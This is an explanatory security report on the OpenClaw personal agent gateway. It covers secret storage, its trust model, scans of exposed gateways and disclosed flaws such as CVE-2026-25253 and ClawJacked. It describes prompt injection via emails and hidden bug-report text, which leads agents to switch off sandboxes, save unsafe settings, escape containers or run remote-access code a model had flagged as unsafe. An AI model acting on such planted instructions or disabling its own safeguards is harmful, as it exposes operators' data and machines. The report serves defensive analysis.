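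### What encryption at rest can and cannot do

Encryption at rest makes stored data unreadable to anyone without the key. FileVault protects the data on a stolen Mac mini this way, even if the thief removes the disk. OpenClaw recommends full-disk encryption for any machine that runs the gateway.

Once the operator has logged in, macOS decrypts files for every program that has permission to open them. A malicious script in a skill can therefore read the file just as the gateway does, without breaking any encryption.

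A backup program reads the decrypted files, so the copy on an external drive or in the cloud is readable unless the backup has its own encryption. Encrypting the secrets file separately would protect the backed-up copy, as long as the key is not in the same backup.

If the secrets are encrypted separately and only a person can supply the key, the service cannot restart unattended, as with FileVault. If the machine can supply the key, another program under the same account can usually get it the same way the gateway does. drqp's *Devcontainer secret storage and the keyring tradeoff*, documentation from a small software project, describes an example. The project's setup script gives its password store an empty password so that it can open without a prompt. This leaves the secrets effectively in plaintext, so the project relies on the host's disk encryption to protect them.

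The Mac's system keychain is a partial exception. It can tie an entry to a particular program and prompt the user before another program reads it. This helps less if the trusted program is a general-purpose interpreter that the agent's commands can also start.

| Threat | Full-disk encryption | Separately encrypted secrets file |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the machine while it is off | Protects | Protects if the key is not readable on the disk |
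| A backup leaks | Protects only if the backup is encrypted too | Protects if the key is not in the backup |
| A malicious program runs under the operator's account | No protection | Little protection once the service can open the file unattended |
| Prompt injection makes the agent read the file | No protection | Little protection, for the same reason |

Another approach is to let the agent use a key without seeing it. As of October 2026, OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes protected entries whose values the control app and command line never display after saving. The agent can ask for a new key, and the operator types it into a masked field, so the key never enters the chat or the model's context.

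To use such a key in a command, the operator has to turn on the egress proxy, a small program on the same machine that handles outgoing web requests and is off by default. The command then receives a placeholder instead of the key, and the proxy substitutes the real key just before the request leaves the machine. It does so only for the exact web hosts that the operator has linked to that key. If a planted instruction makes the agent try to send its OpenAI key to a stranger's server, the proxy refuses the request. A command that bypasses the proxy can send only the placeholder.

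This design may still let a command ignore the placeholder and read the key from the store's database. The proxy serves commands that run directly on the gateway's machine, while commands in a sandbox get neither placeholders nor access to the store. The commands that can use the proxy therefore normally run under the account that owns the database. In its September 2026 documentation, OpenClaw stated that values in the store "are not encrypted at rest" and that file permissions protect them, but those permissions would let the owning account read the database. This is an inference from the documentation, not a test result, but it suggests that the proxy is better at preventing accidental leaks than at stopping an instruction written to find the file.

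OpenClaw points operators who need stronger isolation to 1Password or Vault, which keep credentials outside OpenClaw's database. Auth0 argues that encryption is the wrong remedy and that the agent should receive delegated permissions instead of copies of keys. Auth0 has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the limits of encryption on an unattended machine support it, as does the fact that a stolen credential does less damage when it grants fewer permissions.

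### Who shares the agent's authority

OpenClaw has a single trust boundary around the gateway. According to the project's trust model, everyone who can message an agent with tools therefore shares the authority of those tools. Guests who can message the agent have the same permissions through it as the operator.

Suppose the operator lets the babysitter message the agent to ask about pick-up times. OpenClaw normally answers an unknown sender with a pairing code and doesn't process the message until the operator approves the sender. If the approved babysitter then asks for the latest bank statement, no separate permission check stops the agent from finding and sending it. The babysitter gets the statement unless the model refuses or the operator has already restricted the agent's tools. The operator may not foresee this, because approving the babysitter feels like accepting a contact request.

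According to OpenClaw, most agent failures in practice are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". The project therefore puts its defences in a fixed order. The operator first decides who can talk to the agent (identity), then decides which groups it answers in, which tools it has, how it is sandboxed and what it may do on other devices (scope). The model comes last. OpenClaw tells operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and to set up the other defences so that a manipulated model can do only limited harm.

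The order is sensible because a rule in the gateway's code applies every time, even when the model's judgement fails. It also explains why OpenClaw closes some bug reports without action. The project already assumes that the model can be misled, so it rejects reports that show only that a planted text can mislead the model, without getting past a login, a tool rule or a sandbox.

The identity step controls who can start a conversation with the agent, but not who writes the other text it reads, such as the email about the class trip. Protection against this kind of prompt injection depends mostly on scope, and by default the agent's commands can do anything the operator's account can do. The limited harm that OpenClaw promises in its third step therefore depends on restrictions that the operator has to add.

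Approvals would be one such restriction, but OpenClaw describes them only as guardrails that help carry out the operator's intentions. It recommends sandboxes and separate machines where the operator needs a strong boundary. An approved command can start an interpreter that loads further files, and the approval check does not cover every way this can happen.

### The dispute over secure defaults

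OpenClaw describes its defaults as conservative, and the ones that control access to the agent largely are. On an ordinary installation, the gateway listens only on loopback, most channels require pairing, and the agent answers only in groups that the operator has listed. Documented exceptions include a few workplace channels, which treat every member of the workspace as trusted, and container images, which accept connections from outside the container by default. An operator who chooses a container for safety therefore has to make sure that the gateway requires a password or token.

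In August 2026, the technology news site The Register criticised OpenClaw 2.0 for storing secrets unencrypted and leaving the sandbox off by default. OpenClaw's own September documentation confirms that the secret store is unencrypted, and TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) reports that sandboxing remains off by default. *OpenClaw 2.0 míří do firem*, from the Czech technology site Root.cz, adds that version 2.0 uses Docker containers only if the operator chooses to. TechSpot also mentions safer options, including new masked prompts and an optional connection to 1Password.

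The rest of the dispute is about who OpenClaw is for. Steinberger says it is built for one trusted person per agent. If that person shares the agent with people she doesn't trust, they can use its tools too, which he calls "the design, not a hidden auth bug". He advises groups and companies to turn on sandboxing. He doesn't claim that the result is safe for everyone, and writes that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default.

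This was a reasonable position for the software's first users, because a programmer who installs experimental software on a spare computer can be expected to read the security pages. Sims's early TechSpot report, *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*, described an installation process meant for power users and noted Steinberger's own warning that the agent was not a polished product. O'Reilly, who was advising OpenClaw on security by March 2026, put it more bluntly in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. He calls OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment" and says that no perfectly secure set-up exists.

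Version 2.0 is for a wider public. OpenClaw says in its announcement that it cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup, so that people reach their first conversation sooner and finish the setup by talking to the agent. Its examples are school emails and a present for a father. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) in February that most average users were unlikely to fully understand the security problems, and the new release is aimed at more of those users. He also pointed out that the same access makes such an agent both interesting and dangerous, and no default setting removes that conflict.

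The missing sandbox is a more serious problem than the missing encryption. Encrypting the store would mainly help if a backup leaked, and it would do little against a malicious skill on a machine that has to restart unattended. The identity step doesn't protect against an agent that has been misled, but a sandbox limits what such an agent can reach. The drawback is that a command in a Linux container can't operate the Mac's own apps, which are why many people bought the Mac. An experienced operator can weigh that tradeoff, but a parent who set up the agent by chatting with it has probably never seen the setting.

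## Internet scans of exposed gateways

An exposed gateway is one that answers connections from the public internet, whether or not it requires a password. An attacker who gets past the login can give the agent orders through the same control page the operator uses, without having to plant an instruction in an email and hope that the model follows it. In 2026, published counts of exposed OpenClaw gateways ranged from a few hundred to more than 600,000. Real growth explains part of that range, but much of it comes from differences in what people counted.

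### How a gateway becomes reachable

A program that accepts network connections listens on an address and a port, a number that distinguishes the services on one machine. OpenClaw's gateway uses port 18789 by default. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, meaning all of the machine's network interfaces, rather than only on loopback, any device that can send traffic to the machine can connect to the gateway.

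At home, those other devices are usually the phones, televisions and guests' laptops on the same network, because the router drops unsolicited connections from outside. To open the control page from work, the operator might add a port forwarding rule, which tells the router to pass outside traffic for port 18789 to the Mac mini. If the gateway listens on all interfaces, that rule exposes it to the public internet. A rented server usually has its own public address and no home router in front of it, so listening on all interfaces can be enough to expose the gateway.

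In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz, who works for the internet-scanning security company Bitsight, describes how people exposed their gateways in early 2026. During OpenClaw's setup, the operator chose a listening mode, and the option called "LAN", for local network, meant 0.0.0.0, or all network interfaces. That label is misleading on a rented server, where one of those interfaces is public. An operator who chose it and opened the page from elsewhere then got an error, because the browser could not prove its identity over an unencrypted connection. The error message included the name of a setting that turned off this check. The gateway still required a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a".

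The other common workaround was a reverse proxy, a web server that passes outside requests on to another program. When the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, strangers can reach the gateway even if it listens only on loopback. Every request then comes from the machine itself, so the gateway may treat a stranger as a local user. Cruz warns that this could leave a gateway completely open, with no authentication.

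OpenClaw has since closed much of this gap. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, as of October 2026, a gateway with a token or password rejects logins through a proxy on the same machine until the operator lists that proxy as trusted. The proxy must also overwrite the part of the request that contains the visitor's address, because if it only adds to what the visitor sent, the visitor can supply a false address. The gateway now will not start with a blank password or a published example password, though a password shorter than 24 characters only produces a warning in the security audit.

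Containers can also expose a gateway that the firewall appears to block. When an operator publishes a container's port, Docker, the most widely used container software, sends the traffic through its own forwarding rules on Linux. UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, mainly filters traffic addressed to the machine itself. An operator can therefore block port 18789 in UFW and see the rule listed as active while the gateway is still reachable from the internet. OpenClaw recommends putting the rules in a chain called DOCKER-USER, which Docker checks first, and adding a matching set for IPv6, the newer address system. It also suggests scanning the machine's public address afterwards, a useful check because a rule that names the wrong network card can fail without an error.

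### What the gateway announces at home

Someone already on the home network may not need to search for the gateway, because OpenClaw can announce it to nearby devices through multicast DNS, the system that printers and speakers use. These announcements let the operator's phone find the gateway. As of October 2026, they start automatically on a Mac, but operators of other systems have to turn them on.

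By default, the announcement contains the gateway's role, port and connection type. A fuller mode, which the operator must turn on, adds the machine's name, the port for SSH (a remote login service) and the OpenClaw program's location on the disk, which often includes the operator's username. A guest with the Wi-Fi password, or an attacker who controls an old smart television, could then learn an account name and where to try logging in. The announcement doesn't open any port to the internet and normally stays within the local network, so it doesn't affect the public counts.

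### How a scan works and what it counts

A scanning company tries to connect to chosen ports on all public internet addresses. If a machine answers, the scanner requests a page and compares the response with known fingerprints of OpenClaw. Bitsight's general scanner checks hundreds of ports and takes a long time to cover the internet. For OpenClaw, the company built a separate probe that checked only port 18789 and finished in a few hours, so it could run every day.

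Finding port 18789 open shows only that some program answered, because other software can use that port too. A recognised page is better evidence, and most published counts use it. For *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the scanning company Censys searched for the page titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control". SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, relied mainly on the small icon that a browser shows next to the title, along with encryption certificates and domain names.

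The number of gateways a scan finds can vary greatly with the fingerprint and ports used. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the threat-intelligence company Hunt.io, compared several fingerprints on the same data. On OpenClaw's default ports, patterns in the web server's technical headers matched 8,260 gateways, while exact matches of the page's content found about 6,800. Across all ports, a title search found 17,470, with 47.3 per cent on port 18789 and another 49 per cent on the standard web ports, 80 and 443, probably because many operators had put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway.

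The gateway pages that scans find are often login pages. Censys observed that most of the gateways it could reach required a token. HackingPassion, a security weblog, reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester who found the exposed Signal account, located over 1,800 control panels in January and that eight were completely open. Eight is a minimum, and it doesn't show what share of the panels were open, because someone has to test a panel to learn whether it is protected. Researchers who scan the internet have good reason not to test strangers' machines, and Bitsight demonstrated its attacks only on its own installation.

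Counts of vulnerable gateways also depend on a judgement, usually about which version is running. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* calls every gateway it found vulnerable to one flaw, but a matching page title doesn't show whether the operator has installed the fix. SecurityScorecard's figure for the vulnerable share is 63 per cent in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and 35.4 per cent in the company's own *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. The two figures may cover different flaws, or different moments, since the company updated its public dashboard every 15 minutes.

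### The counts of 2026

The January figures are small and rough. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, records that a researcher found "hundreds" of exposed control interfaces on 25 January. A user report quoted in *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), an academic study of OpenClaw's security problems, gives a figure of more than 900 gateways. AI CERTs, a training company, gives a range of 780 to 1,842 and notes that duplicate entries inflated early lists. Cruz discovered that one map circulated as the distribution of OpenClaw gateways actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

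The table gives the counts whose dates and methods are clear enough to compare. The last count comes from the security weblog CyberDesserts, which searched Censys's data and published the result in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source | What was counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–27 January | Bitsight, in Cruz | Distinct gateways seen by the slow general scanner | Almost 1,000 |
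| 31 January | Censys | Pages with a recognised title | 21,639 |
| 27 January–8 February | Bitsight, in Cruz | Distinct gateways seen on port 18789 in daily scans | Over 30,000 |
| 3 February (published) | Hunt.io, in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Pages with a recognised title, on any port | 17,470 |
| 9 February (published) | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | Gateways matching icons, certificates or domain names | 40,214 at 28,663 addresses |
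| 31 March | Censys data, in CyberDesserts | Gateways recognised on four ports | 63,070 |

The number of exposed gateways did grow in late January. Censys saw it rise from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and Bitsight, which probed daily using the same method, found 177 per cent more gateways on 28 January than on the day before. Censys may have missed some, because its published search did not include the title "OpenClaw Control", which had begun to appear on 30 January. The February rows are weaker evidence of growth, because Bitsight's total includes every distinct gateway it saw over 13 days, including those that had since gone offline, whereas a single day's search is closer to a snapshot.

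SecurityScorecard's best-known figure is missing from the table. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, attributes a count of more than 135,000 gateways to the company and calls this a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. In its own post, SecurityScorecard reports more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours and says the number kept growing. The count probably rose because the company's search was still working through the internet or had begun to match more kinds of response, not because people installed another 95,000 public gateways in a day. A total read from a changing dashboard isn't enough to confirm this.

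CyberDesserts compares its own count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by roughly 53 per cent in six weeks. But its search covered only four ports, and nearly all the results came from port 18789. If that port still accounted for 47.3 per cent of all gateways, as in Hunt.io's February data, the total at the end of March would have been about 133,000, close to SecurityScorecard's figure. This estimate is crude because operators may have changed ports since February, but it makes the reported fall doubtful.

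Larger totals have weaker support. According to Claw Times, a news site about OpenClaw, Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks looked up the number in Censys during an interview at a security conference and saw almost 500,000, up from 230,000 a week before. *ASTELD* (2026), an academic paper that classifies AI agents, repeats the half million, dating it to late March, but did not measure exposure itself. CyberDesserts' published search of Censys's data gave 63,070 at about the same time, and even the estimate of 133,000 is far below Maor's number. Without his query, there is no way to tell what else he counted.

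*250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) reports that a public "watchboard" listed 250,586 gateways, while *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) gives its total as 605,904. Neither total comes with a stated scanning method. The watchboard also advertises a commercial service for running agents safely. *OpenClaw Security Catastrophe* (Tiamat, 2026) repeats another popular claim, that 93 per cent of some 42,000 exposed gateways had a critical authentication bypass. This claim is also second-hand, and it is hard to reconcile with the login pages Censys saw.

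### Did the default setting cause the exposure?

In February, several news sites blamed OpenClaw's default setting for the exposed gateways. Techzine reported that the gateway automatically listened on 0.0.0.0, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the same claim from SecurityScorecard. Censys, however, had written on 31 January that OpenClaw listened only locally by default.

*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a reply published on GitHub, checked SecurityScorecard's claim against the code of version 2026.2.6-3. In an ordinary installation, the gateway listened on loopback by default. The supplied Docker configuration listened on all interfaces, because a program that listens only on a container's loopback can't receive connections from outside the container. The claim was therefore correct for Docker but wrong for the ordinary installation. OpenClaw's documentation of October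 2026 describes the same defaults.

The reply is openly on the project's side, and its claim that commands need human confirmation by default doesn't match OpenClaw's current documentation. However, it cites the specific line of code that sets the listening address, and Censys independently agrees on that point.

Only the authentication change can be dated. Before 26 January 2026, the gateway refused to listen beyond loopback if the operator had set authentication to "none". From that day, it refused whenever no token or password existed. The new check is stricter because, judging by the two versions, an operator could previously have selected token authentication without setting a token. The first version under the OpenClaw name removed the "none" mode altogether, according to release notes quoted by Cruz. The October documentation mentions such a mode again, but a gateway that listens beyond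 loopback still won't start without authentication.

None of this evidence records a change in the default from all interfaces to loopback on ordinary machines. An earlier change is possible, because the code check covers only a February version, so there is some doubt about the default on the oldest gateways. Old gateways were numerous, since 78 per cent of the gateways in SecurityScorecard's count still displayed the name Clawdbot or Moltbot.

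The default setting therefore does little to explain why ordinary installations were exposed. Cruz puts more weight on people who wanted to reach their agent from anywhere and followed online influencers' advice to rent a server. It is unknown how much the Docker default contributed, because a gateway in a container returns the same page as any other. The developers still bear some responsibility. *InferD* (2026), a paper about decoys that imitate AI servers, argues that exposure is predictable when software assumes a trusted network and leaves the operator to provide one. Its example is Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Ollama listens on loopback by default, but its documented setup for several users opens it to every interface. OpenClaw's "LAN" option made a similar mistake easy.

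### Homes, decoys and duplicates

Very few of the machines in these counts appear to be in homes. Hunt.io checked the networks of 2,500 of its addresses and found that 98.6 per cent belonged to hosting and cloud companies. Only 20 addresses were on the networks of internet providers, where home connections normally are, and 16 were on business lines. If the sample is representative, about 140 of the 17,470 gateways were on internet providers' networks. CyberDesserts later found that about half of its 63,070 gateways were on servers rented from three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

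Far more people than that probably run OpenClaw at home, but a scanner can't detect a gateway behind a router that forwards no traffic to it. A Mac mini with the default settings is therefore missing from these totals, which are a poor guide to how many home agents exist or how well their owners protect them. An attacker can't connect to such a machine directly from the internet, which would be the simplest attack, but a malicious web page or email can still reach an agent whose gateway listens only on loopback. Scans also miss many gateways behind tunnels, services that relay visitors without revealing the machine's address. Censys noted that many operators reportedly used Cloudflare tunnels, but it found no reliable figure for how many.

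Other errors make the totals too high. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 gateways shared 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address, so 40,214 is not a count of separate machines. A computer can also appear twice in a total collected over several days if its provider gives it a new address. Researchers also run honeypots, which are decoys that imitate an exposed service to attract attackers. *InferD* explains that a honeypot only has to show the visible fingerprint of an ordinary exposed installation, so a scan that looks for that fingerprint can count the honeypot as real.

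Academic measurement could eventually correct some of these errors, but the closest studies concern other software. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) follows exposed Ollama servers over time. *InferD* cites a scan of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, many of which lacked both authentication and encryption. Those services run models, and many can't access anyone's mailbox, so the results can't be applied to personal agents. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* does cover OpenClaw, but it uses users' reports instead of scans. Access problems, including exposed gateways and agents that exceeded their permissions, made up 35.3 per cent of the weaknesses it identified. That figure is a share of reported problems, and users who have had no trouble rarely write reports.

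Decoys also show that attackers look for these gateways. Cruz quotes a team that put a decoy on port 18789 and received the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, while the more skilled ones ignored the language model and tried to get past the gateway's login. SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects attack data from volunteers, reported a decoy that logged 52 requests looking for OpenClaw and other AI services between 10 March and 13 April. CyberDesserts cites data from the monitoring company GreyNoise, which saw 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 on 31 March and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Some of those probes were probably meant for other software on the same port, but an operator who forwards the port for even a weekend can still expect strangers to probe it.

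## Code reviews and disclosed flaws

A gateway that listens only on loopback does not show up in internet scans, because no outside machine can connect to it. But the operator's browser can connect to it, and the browser also runs code from the websites she visits. In early 2026, security researchers disclosed two flaws in OpenClaw that let a web page reach a loopback gateway through the browser.

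### A link that gave away the login token

The operator manages OpenClaw through a control page, and her browser stores the gateway's token so she doesn't have to enter it each time. In early versions, a link to this page could also set the address of the gateway it connected to. According to the project's advisory (OSV, *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq*, 2026), the page didn't check this address, and as soon as it loaded, it connected and sent the stored token there. If the operator clicked a link that contained the address of an attacker's server, the attacker received her token. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-25253.

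The security company depthfirst found a flaw in OpenClaw with an automated code scanner. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains that one part of the program saved an address, another opened a connection to it, and a third attached a token. Each step was safe by itself, and the flaw appeared only when the scanner followed the address through all three.

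An attacker with a stolen token still could not reach a home machine's gateway directly from the internet, but a second missing check let him connect through the operator's browser. Browsers normally prevent a page from one site from reading another site's data, but this rule does not cover WebSockets, the long-lived connections that the control page uses. For these, the browser reports which site the page came from, and the server must decide whether to accept the connection. A researcher at depthfirst found that OpenClaw's gateway did not check this information. A malicious page in the operator's browser could therefore connect to the gateway on her computer and log in with the stolen token.

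The token carried administrator rights, including permission to change the approval rules and sandbox settings. In depthfirst's demonstration, the attacking page switched off both protections through the gateway's normal interface and then ran a command on the machine. Even a carefully configured sandbox therefore gave no protection against this attack.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The operator must now confirm a new gateway address before the control page connects to it. This stops the silent leak, but she still has to refuse any address she doesn't recognise. depthfirst advises replacing any token that may have leaked.

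The agent's own tools had a similar mistake. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes a gateway tool that accepted almost any gateway address in a tool call, so the tool could make the home machine try to connect to a server someone else chose. The entry links to version 2026.2.14 for the fix.

### ClawJacked and the guessed password

In the flaw known as ClawJacked, the attacking web page guessed the gateway's password, so it did not need a stolen token. Oasis Security discovered the flaw and published its report, *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), on 26 February. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after Oasis reported it.

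The accompanying technical paper, *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026), traces the flaw to three weaknesses. By then the gateway checked which site a connection came from, but only if the connecting program identified itself as the control page or the web chat, so a malicious page could avoid the check by claiming to be something else. The gateway also treated every connection from the same computer as local, so it approved the page as a new trusted device without asking the operator. Finally, its limit on wrong passwords did not apply to these local connections.

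In Oasis's laboratory, a web page made more than 300 password guesses a second. At that rate, it could try 10,000 common passwords in about 30 seconds and 100,000 in roughly five minutes. Trying every combination of eight random lowercase letters would take about 22 years. The attack therefore threatened passwords that people make up themselves, but hardly threatened long random tokens like the one OpenClaw's setup generates by default as of October 2026.

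Oasis writes that any website could take over the agent without user interaction. The project's advisory, in GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional", because the operator had to open a malicious page and have a password the page could guess. The advisory's description is more accurate, although neither condition is rare.

According to Luz, in early 2026 Chrome, Edge and most Firefox configurations let an ordinary encrypted web page open a WebSocket to the computer the browser was running on without a permission prompt, while Safari blocked the connection.

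Keeping OpenClaw on a dedicated Mac mini and browsing on a laptop would not by itself have prevented the attack. OpenClaw can control a browser too, and an agent that researches flights at night opens pages that nobody has checked. If one of those pages had contained the attack, it would have run on the same machine as the gateway. This variant is an inference, since Oasis demonstrated the attack on a person's browser.

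Several pages confuse the two flaws. RootShell's *OpenClaw's Local Agent Flaw (CVE-2026-25253) Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Your AI Assistant* (2026) gives ClawJacked the CVE number of the earlier token leak. The correct number is almost certainly CVE-2026-32025. Oasis's report contains no CVE number, but NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* describes the same password guessing through a browser and the same fixed version. Paganini's *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (2026) gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26, but Oasis and the project's advisory both give 2026.2.25.

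### Login attempts from the same machine

OpenClaw now treats browsers differently from other local programs. According to the late 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Rate limiting*, ten wrong passwords or tokens within a minute lock out the sender for five minutes. Loopback connections are exempt by default so that a mistake cannot lock operators out of their own command-line tools. Connections from a web page never get this exemption, even when the browser is on the same machine, and operators cannot change that.

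With this limit, a page would need about three and a half days to try 10,000 passwords, which once took 30 seconds. The gateway counts failures separately for each website, so an attacker with many web addresses could go faster, but would still need the operator's browser to keep the attacker's pages open.

Other programs on the same machine face a weaker limit. The gateway delays its response after each wrong password but never locks them out. OpenClaw acknowledges that this does not stop a program that opens many connections at once, because the gateway checks each password before the delay begins. The gateway also allows at most 128 unauthenticated connections at a time from one address, including loopback. It still automatically approves new devices that connect directly over loopback with a valid password or token.

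The remaining gap matters mainly on a shared computer. A malicious skill running under the operator's account can usually read the gateway's token from the settings file, so it doesn't need to guess. A program running under another account, such as a game a teenager installed on the family Mac, cannot read that file but can still connect to the gateway and try to guess the token. A long random token makes guessing impractical.

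### A service that can edit its own settings

OpenClaw's agent has a tool for changing the gateway's settings, so the operator can request changes in conversation. Only the owner's sessions can use this tool, but the owner's agent also reads email, and an instruction planted in an email could lead the model to call the tool. The project therefore added a guard to keep the model from changing settings that only the operator should control.

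The guard worked from a list of forbidden settings that the developers maintained by hand. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) reports that the list omitted several important ones, including the sandbox rules, the gateway's login and the choice of plugins. Version 2026.4.20 closed these gaps, but others remained because the program had gained new settings faster than the developers had added them to the list. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), a manipulated model could still save unsafe changes to how commands run, how the gateway forwards credentials and the operator's rules. In version 2026.4.23, the project replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted changes, mainly to prompts and the choice of model, and the guard now refuses all other changes.

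In a program that releases new versions every few days, a list of settings the model may change is much safer than a list of settings it may not. If the developers forget to put a setting on the permitted list, the operator just has to change it herself, whereas the model can change any setting they leave off a forbidden list.

According to OSV, malicious changes to the settings could survive a restart. A service that starts automatically could therefore run for months with its sandbox off after one successful attack by email, while appearing to work normally. An operator who suspects an attack needs to compare the settings file with a copy made before it.

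The guard covers only this tool, so the agent could still edit the settings file with a shell command. The fix therefore helps most when the operator has also restricted the agent's commands and file access.

The other advisory concerns a credential that can change all these settings. When the operator opened the control page from the Mac app, the app put the gateway's token and password in the page's web address. The page then saved the token where scripts on the page could read it. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) lists version 2026.3.7 as the fix. Browsers commonly keep addresses in their history and may copy that history to the owner's other devices, so a token from the Mac mini could end up on a family tablet.

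Anyone who found the token and could reach the gateway would have had administrator rights. The settings guard would not have stopped them, because it restricts the model, not people who log in. Updating the app doesn't delete old history entries, but replacing the token and the password makes any forgotten copies useless.

### The IBM code analysis

Software updates fixed all the flaws above. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM Research, argues that OpenClaw also has a weakness that no single update can remove. The team ran penetration tests (authorised attacks) on two commercial agent products in 2025, then analysed OpenClaw's security design from its code as of February 2026.

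The first product was an assistant that suggested fixes for bugs reported on GitHub. The testers hid instructions in a bug report so that they were invisible on the displayed page but still reached the model in the raw text. A developer could therefore approve the report for processing without seeing the instructions. The assistant could run only certain commands, but some of those could start other programs, and the testers used them to take control of its container. From there they could reach stored copies of other projects' code.

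The second product let customers build their own agents, with few restrictions on the code they ran. When the testers asked for code to give them remote access, the model classified it as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

OpenClaw also relies heavily on lists of permitted people, tools and commands. Eykholt and colleagues found that these permission rules exist at several levels (the whole installation, an agent, a session and a tool) and that the order of priority among these levels is complicated. An operator can easily write a rule that doesn't do what she intended, and an automated audit may miss the mistake because the rule is still valid.

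The paper describes self-modification as the intrinsic weakness. The agent runs with the operator's own rights and no sandbox, so it can change its own program files and settings. The paper argues that a planted instruction could in theory make the agent disable its security features one by one. If the operator also allows administrator commands without a password, a hijacked session could change the machine's passwords and keep control of it.

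The researchers describe this attack as theoretical and report no success rate against OpenClaw, so the paper shows that the design permits the attack but not how often a model would carry it out. The two advisories on the settings guard make the argument more convincing because they document a working way for a manipulated model to save unsafe settings.

The paper also lists OpenClaw's existing defences, including scans of skills, optional containers, and formal verification (mathematical proofs about how the software behaves) for six parts of the system. The repository with the verification work had been removed and its details were unknown, so outsiders could not check what the developers had proved.

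### What 512 findings measure

A widely repeated claim is that OpenClaw has 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical. NexGenData, in *OpenClaw's 512 Vulnerabilities*, attributes the count to a Kaspersky security audit. That attribution is second-hand, and the audit's author, method and total remain unconfirmed.

AISLE, a company that uses an automated AI system to find flaws in code, counted 73 published OpenClaw advisories in mid-February 2026, 15 of which reported flaws it had found. An advisory usually describes a problem that the developers have accepted as real, while an audit may count every suspicious line, repeated warnings about the same mistake, and flaws in third-party software the program uses. The gap between 73 and 512 therefore does not necessarily mean that hundreds of flaws were still secret.

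OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* reports that the code contained `eval`, an instruction that runs text as a program, 100 times. Each use should be checked, but it is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the text. A count of risky instructions could also miss CVE-2026-25253, since each of its three steps was harmless by itself.

The advisories differ widely in importance. GitLab's list includes a leaked Telegram bot token, which could affect many households, and a cleanup routine that could stop other users' programs on a shared computer, which matters little on a Mac mini with one user. Severity ratings are also inconsistent. NVD's entry for the ClawJacked flaw rates it 7.5 out of 10, or high, while GitLab's rates it 4.7, or medium. GitLab's score is based on the attacker being unable to read any data, but in Oasis's demonstration the attacker gained access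 to the agent's conversations and logs.

The number of advisories also grows when more people look for flaws. It therefore partly reflects how much scrutiny a program has received, but it doesn't measure the chance that somebody will attack a particular home. A similar agent with three advisories may be safer than OpenClaw, or nobody may have examined it closely.

### Reports that the project closes

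OpenClaw's trust model puts everyone who uses a gateway inside one boundary, so when someone reports that one user can read another's conversations there, the project treats this as intended behavior. It responds the same way to reports based on the assumption that a session label works as a login, and to complaints about features that are off by default and that the operator has to configure.

Some rejected reports are mistaken, such as those about missing signature checks on a Discord route that does not exist in the code. Others apply advice for public websites to a private service, such as reports that a gateway listening only on loopback does not require browsers to use encrypted connections.

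A copy of the project's security policy in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5* adds that powerful features, such as running scripts in a browser, are not flaws by themselves. A vulnerability report has to show that somebody got past a login, a rule or a sandbox. ClawJacked met this test because a web page got past the login, and the settings guard flaw met it because the project had explicitly promised to keep the model away from those settings.

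These rules help developers, who would otherwise have to treat every case of a misled model as a new bug, but they are less useful for judging the risk at home. If a planted email makes the agent send out the operator's tax return with a tool it is allowed to use, the developers may not count this as a flaw, even though the operator's private data has been exposed.

### Old versions and automatic updates

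An autostarted service can run for months without anyone thinking about its version. Restarting it doesn't update it, because the service manager starts the same installed program. In SecurityScorecard's February count, most gateways still displayed a name that the project had dropped at about the time it fixed CVE-2026-25253. This suggests that old versions are common, at least on rented servers.

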